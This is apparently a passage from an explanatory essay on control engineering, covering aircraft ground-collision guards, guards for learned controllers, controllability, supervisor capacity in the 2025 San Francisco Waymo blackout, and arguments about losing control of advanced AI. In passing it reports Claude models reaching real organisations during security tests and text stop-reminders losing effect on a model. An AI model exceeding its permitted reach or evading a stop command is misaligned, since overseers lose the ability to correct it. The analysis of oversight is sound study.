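*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots. In the first year, trust was moderate at best. Early errors had made pilots uncertain about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. The 1.5-second limit therefore matters for safety as well as comfort, because a guard gives no protection when it is switched off.

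Activation rates rose from about 10% in the first year to 20% in the second and 34% in the third. Lyons does not define the rate, but it is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. In the second year, pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of unwanted activation, and by the third year a fix was on its way.

Trust was nevertheless very high by then. Lyons attributes this partly to the well-known saves, including the video of the student's recovery, and partly to pilots understanding the system better. Chevrons on the pilot's display made activations predictable, and training had made the recovery manoeuvre familiar. Only 77 pilots answered the third survey, compared with 142 in the first, so the two samples may have differed.

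#### A guard that failed with the aircraft

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 with Auto GCAS crashed in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) reports that investigators found the aircraft had partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, the navigation system, the main horizon display and Auto GCAS had all failed without warning messages. The pilot was in thick cloud, and the main and backup horizon instruments disagreed. He ejected safely 710 feet above the ground, less than three minutes after take-off.

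Nobody can say whether a working Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft. But the power failure that disoriented the pilot also disabled the guard, so he lost it when he needed it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. They can give a guard its own power supply and sensors, but this adds expense and weight, and it doesn't help if both sets of sensors rely on the same faulty map or if one storm blinds them all.

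More aircraft are getting the system despite these limits. The US Navy will begin installing it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up installation after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and that new flight-control software arrived for testing that July.

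### Guards for learned controllers

Learned controllers need guards even more than pilots do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that learned robot policies are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations and can be fooled by inputs designed to mislead them. A guard can limit the consequences of these weaknesses even if nobody understands the network, but it does not remove them.

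The steering network that learned from a careful driver adds an error each second of 2 cm plus half the car's current distance from the driver's line. Suppose a guard keeps the car within 50 cm of the line by letting it use up at most half of the remaining margin each second.

| Second | Network alone (cm) | With guard (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
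| 7 | 64.3 | 44.1 |
| 8 | 98.5 | 47.0 |

The guard does nothing for the first five seconds. After that it keeps the car inside the limit, but the network keeps steering outwards, so the car ends up driving safely but just under 50 cm from where it should be. The guard also has to measure the car's position independently, because if it relied on the network's reading of the camera images, it could share the error it was supposed to correct.

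Engineers can also use the guard's interventions to find states in which the network goes wrong and add those states to the training data, much as DAgger does with an expert's corrections.

Proofs for learned controllers can take minutes even for small simulated vehicles. That is acceptable before the machine runs, but a guard has to decide in a fraction of a second.

### Harms that are hard to express as a set

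A guard needs a safe set described by quantities it can measure. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must stay out of the conference room when it is occupied, keep returning to two offices, and visit the break room at least once. The first rule is easy to express as a safe set, because being in the occupied room is an unsafe state. The other two are not, because the robot could always make the visits later, so there is no moment at which it has failed for good.

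Adding a deadline and a clock solves this. If the robot must reach the break room within an hour, the margin is

h = time left − time needed to get there

and the guard sends the robot off before h falls below zero. This has the same form as the margin for braking.

Guards also work well for money and permissions. In the simulated vending business, a guard could block any purchase that would leave too little to pay the $2 daily fee for the remaining days. A guard that allowed connections only to a list of permitted network addresses would have stopped the Claude models from reaching real organisations during their security tests.

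Price collusion is much harder to guard against. The pricing programs' state contained only prices, and the same high price can result from collusion or from expensive supplies. A fixed cap would block some legitimate increases, and colluding programs could still settle just below it. Deception and manipulation are harder still, because whether a message misleads someone depends on what that person already believes.

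As a fallback, designers can limit how much a system changes in a given time. If a guard lets a price rise by no more than 5% a day, the price can still double, but only after 15 days. That gives people about two weeks to notice the problem and step in.

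## Whether people can keep control of such systems

A guard that limits how fast a system can change gives people time to step in. This helps only if somebody notices the problem, has a response that works and can carry it out in time. Engineers use "controllability" in other senses, and a system can be controllable in those senses even if the people responsible for it can't stop it.

### Three meanings of controllability

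The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined controllability mathematically around 1960. A system is controllable in his sense if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give a very simple system that fails, with two identical states and one input. Suppose one valve feeds two tanks and adds u litres to each of them at every step:

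x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₂ + u

If one tank starts 10 litres fuller than the other, it stays 10 litres fuller whatever anyone does with the valve. If both start empty, they always hold equal amounts.

Kalman's test detects this without trying any inputs. It applies to a system of the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where the matrix A describes how the state carries over to the next step and B how the input enters. For a state of n numbers, the test uses the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Each column is a direction in which an input can push the state, either at once or after some steps. The system passes if n of the columns are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. For the tanks, A changes nothing, so B and AB are both (1, 1), which gives only one independent direction where the test requires two.

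A leak would make the tanks controllable. If the second tank loses half its water at each step, AB becomes (1, 0.5), which points in a different direction from B. The valve can then put 10 litres in the first tank and 8 in the second by adding 4 litres to each, then 6 litres to each at the next step. But to get 8 in the first and 10 in the second, it would first have to remove 4 litres from each. The tanks still pass the test because it allows any input, including a negative one. The result also doesn't depend on who chooses the input, so a machine can pass because its own software can steer it to any state, even if no person can.

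In road safety, controllability is the likelihood that a driver can act in time to prevent harm. The international standard for the safety of car electronics grades it from C0, controllable in general, through C2, where most drivers could prevent injury, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Engineers combine this grade with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the situation arises. For a failure that could kill people in most driving conditions, C3 requires the strictest development level, D, while C2 requires level C and C1 level B. An optimistic view of drivers therefore lowers the development level required for the electronics, much as Boeing's view of pilots lowered the severity rating for a mistaken MCAS activation.

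In ordinary speech, people control a system if they can correct or stop it. The two tanks fail Kalman's controllability test, but anyone can shut the valve. Conversely, the Gripen's computer could normally keep the unstable aircraft in the air, yet over Stockholm the pilot became unable to control it in about 2.5 seconds.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, worked out how many different responses a controller needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used *variety* to mean the number of distinct possibilities.

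Suppose there are 12 disturbances, numbered 0 to 11. The controller detects which one has occurred and responds with 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the disturbance minus the response. The controller is meant to keep the outcome the same every time. The best it can do is respond with the remainder after dividing the disturbance by three, which leaves the four outcomes 0, 3, 6 and 9.

No rule for choosing responses can reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. With three responses for 12 disturbances, the controller must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R possible outcomes, a result called the *law of requisite variety*.

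The same response to two different disturbances often gives the same outcome, though the proof assumes it never does. A thermostat has only two responses, but it can handle many combinations of weather, visitors and open windows because the occupant counts every temperature between about 63 and 67 °F as the same result. The thermostat can also respond again five minutes later. A system that chooses one of three responses three times in a row has 27 possible sequences, which is more than enough for 12 disturbances if it can finish the sequence before the harm occurs.

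The law implies that it is risky for supervisors to rely on a single emergency response such as "stop", which can leave a car in a lay-by but also in a junction or in front of a fire engine.

### Supervision as an outer loop

People who supervise a machine form a second feedback loop around it. They receive reports, alarms or requests for help and send back advice or commands. As with any controller, their correction rate times the delay must stay below about 1.57. If a manager's reports are a week old, correcting more than about 22% of the reported error per day will cause growing swings.

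Supervisors also have limited capacity. Waymo, the robotaxi company, employs remote assistants who answer questions from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Remote operators' workload depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often this happens. The following figures are therefore invented.

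Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help every 30 minutes, and each answer takes an operator 30 seconds. The average number of busy operators is

1,000 × 30 s / 1,800 s ≈ 17

If something makes every car send a request every three minutes instead, the number rises tenfold, to about 167. The table shows what happens if only 23 operators are on duty and each car waits for an answer.

| Each car needs help every | Operators needed | Cars waiting with 23 operators |
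|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 | almost none |
| 20 minutes | 25 | about 80 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | about 540 |
| 3 minutes | 167 | about 860 |

The last column is calculated from the operators' maximum answering rate. The 23 operators can answer 46 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 21.7 minutes on average. A car that needs help every three minutes therefore waits almost 19 minutes each time.

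In the first row, if requests come at random times, about one in ten has to wait, typically for around five seconds. An engineer watching the system on such a day would see nothing wrong. But a 38% rise in requests uses up all the spare capacity. The supervisors are then saturated, as an aircraft's control surfaces are at their maximum speed, and the queue fills with stopped cars.

Connection speed hardly matters compared with waits like these. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The senator's office is right to press companies about such delays, since research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But remote assistants mostly answer questions rather than drive, and a 19-minute wait in the queue is more than 4,000 times as long as the delay from the slower centres.

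### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights blinking.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

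The rule to request confirmation was sensible for one car, but it depended on an assistant being free to answer. That assumption failed because one event triggered requests from many cars at once.

At first, experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested two other possibilities, that the cars had rejected the advice they received or that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests had made the delays spiral. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking one another. If the blocked cars also requested help, delays in answering requests would have produced more requests, but Waymo has not published data that would show whether this happened.

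*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so this figure probably counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

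SFCTA's account of a hearing on 2 March 2026 gives the consequences:

- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them.
- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

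The same surge that delayed Waymo's answers to its cars also made it hard for the city to reach the company to get them moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in at least one case waited 53 minutes on hold.

A larger correction from outside ended the episode. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

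Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a regulators' conference in January, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It apologised at the March hearing but still would not disclose the ratio of operators to cars or when it would have more capacity. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close the system is to its limit on a normal day.

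#### What changed afterwards

Waymo says it can now send information about an outage to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to ask for help. This is better than hiring ten times as many assistants, because it prevents the requests. But sending every car the same message can't by itself untangle cars that block one another. Smith points out that this may require someone to move particular cars first. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its hotline training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

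Regulators oversee those who supervise the vehicles, but this feedback loop takes months. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars out of it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, more than six months after the blackout.

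The rules also gave the department more ways to respond. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit after its 2023 accident. In November 2026, by contrast, the department banned Waymo only from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone, hurting nobody, and that such incidents had continued despite earlier corrective measures. In Ashby's terms, the regulators had gained variety, but they used it only after Waymo's own corrections had failed.

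### Ironies of automation

People in a control loop are not necessarily good at the tasks left to them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an analysis based mainly on industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

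Operators also lose skills they don't use, so someone who has watched a machine for months may be clumsy when it fails, just when an unusual problem demands the most skill. Even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, according to research Bainbridge cites. A system that almost never needs help may therefore require the most investment in training.

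Waymo's remote assistants don't have to stay alert for trouble, because they respond to requests from the car. But the car has to detect that it is in trouble before anyone can help, and the assistant must then quickly understand an unfamiliar street and can get it wrong. The companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but US accident investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The ability to refuse advice can protect a car from such mistakes, but a car that refuses too readily is harder for people to correct.

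### The argument for loss of control

These difficulties suggest a general argument that people can't be sure of controlling advanced autonomous systems:

1. What a system does depends on the whole feedback loop.
2. Designers determine only part of that loop.
3. Nobody can list in advance everything the surroundings might do.
4. Correcting a system takes time and enough different responses.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee that people will keep control.

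The opening premise is true of most behaviour people care about, but some limits hold in any surroundings. For example, a program with no way to send money can't overspend, whatever inputs it receives.

Designers partly choose how much of the loop they control. Engineers who build a lift also build the shaft it runs in and the doors that keep people out. Anthropic's testers could have controlled almost everything their models could affect by cutting the models off from the internet. A robotaxi company has chosen an environment it mostly can't control, because its customers want to go to places on public roads.

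The premise about surroundings has gained a good deal of support since the blackout from two incidents in which instructions for dark traffic lights would not have helped. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos in a San Francisco park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company paused its service in the city when cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

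But designers don't always need a list. The feedback cruise control copes with hills and headwinds, though its rule mentions neither. Many engineers would therefore say that feedback makes machines more predictable, and they are usually right about the quantity a sensor measures. Designers can often use a bound on the disturbances instead of a list, as in proofs that a system stays within an invariant set. But by Bode's integral, a loop that suppresses some disturbances usually amplifies others. And a flooded street, unlike a headwind, may leave the car with no safe action, however accurately the car measures its speed.

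Correction is too slow if the harm becomes irreversible first. Two weeks is plenty of time to reverse a price rise, but 2.5 seconds was too little for a pilot. Designers can allow more time for correction by slowing the system down, requiring approval before irreversible actions, or giving the guard a larger margin. All of these measures have drawbacks, and a company will be tempted to skip them if its competitors do.

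Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "guarantee" means. Nobody can guarantee anything about a machine, or a bridge, under all conceivable conditions. Engineers give conditional guarantees, written W, S ⊨ R, meaning that the requirements R are met if the environment assumptions W hold and the machine meets its specification S. The argument, which would apply equally to a gas boiler, shows that such assumptions will remain, but not that they are likely to fail.

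It has more force for systems that, unlike a boiler, can affect their own supervision. If a manager judges an agent's work by the agent's own summaries, the manager's sensor is part of the system it is supposed to measure, and its accuracy depends on the agent. The manager needs independent checks, just as a car's guard needs its own measurement of the car's position, but such checks are expensive for a long piece of office work.

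### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in 1960 that machines that learn can go beyond their designers' limitations, and he cited a draughts program that had learned to beat its author. People might be able to understand such a machine in principle, but if it acts faster than they can evaluate it, they may understand it too late to intervene. A driver can similarly see a wall too late to brake. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

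Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, unless it malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel was right that people supply a machine's rules, but this doesn't answer Wiener's point that people may react too slowly to stop it. The car in Wiener's example has no will, yet it can hit a wall before the driver stops it. Boeing supplied the rules behind every automatic nose-down command on the 737 MAX. Samuel knew every rule in his checkers program, but he could not have listed in advance the moves it would use to beat him.

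The reply is more persuasive against the idea that a machine might spontaneously develop ambitions, which is how some people read such warnings. Modern learned controllers weaken the reply even there, because their programmers supply a training method and data, but nobody writes the resulting rules. For example, after OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for playful answers, it began mentioning goblins.

### A proof from computability

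Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tried to settle the question with a proof. It goes like this:

1. Suppose a checking procedure could examine any program and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Build a new program that runs T in a harmless way and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes. The checking procedure could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

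No procedure can always decide whether a superintelligent machine will do harm, because such a machine could run any program. The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which is also why reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general.

The proof is sound, but critics object that it has little to do with superintelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and people use laptops without a perfect test for harm. The proof also concerns a checker that must give the right answer every time. It doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that blocks everything it can't prove safe, though this would block some harmless actions too.

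Time limits weaken the result further. It is decidable whether a given program does something harmful in its first million steps, since one can run it in isolation for that long and look. In practice, though, the harm usually happens outside the computer, so the checker would need a model of the world and a definition of harm, which a faster processor does not provide.

### Stopping a system in the middle of a task

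Several proposals in 2026 focused on keeping AI under human control, a simpler requirement than a proof. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop an advanced AI model mid-task, according to The Next Web. The company's draft code of conduct, reported by THE Journal in September, requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. California already requires robotaxi companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override.

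People's ability to stop a system depends on the whole outer loop, in which a supervisor monitors the system and intervenes. Suppose a software agent acts every two seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem and press the stop button. The agent takes 30 more actions in that time. If any of them could make a payment or delete a database, pressing the button could be too late, so the agent needs to ask for approval beforehand. With many agents, these requests form a queue for the supervisor.

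The stop command also has to work without the agent's cooperation. A stop instruction sent to a language model as text is one more input to the controller, so its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model much less often once a few of the model's own turns followed it. Ending the program that runs the model's tool calls works regardless of how the model interprets its input, provided that no other copy is running and no action is already under way.

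Finally, the system needs a safe place to stop. Engineers of driverless cars use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably shouldn't count as highly automated. Most of the robotaxis that blocked San Francisco had already stopped, and the city needed someone to get them moving.
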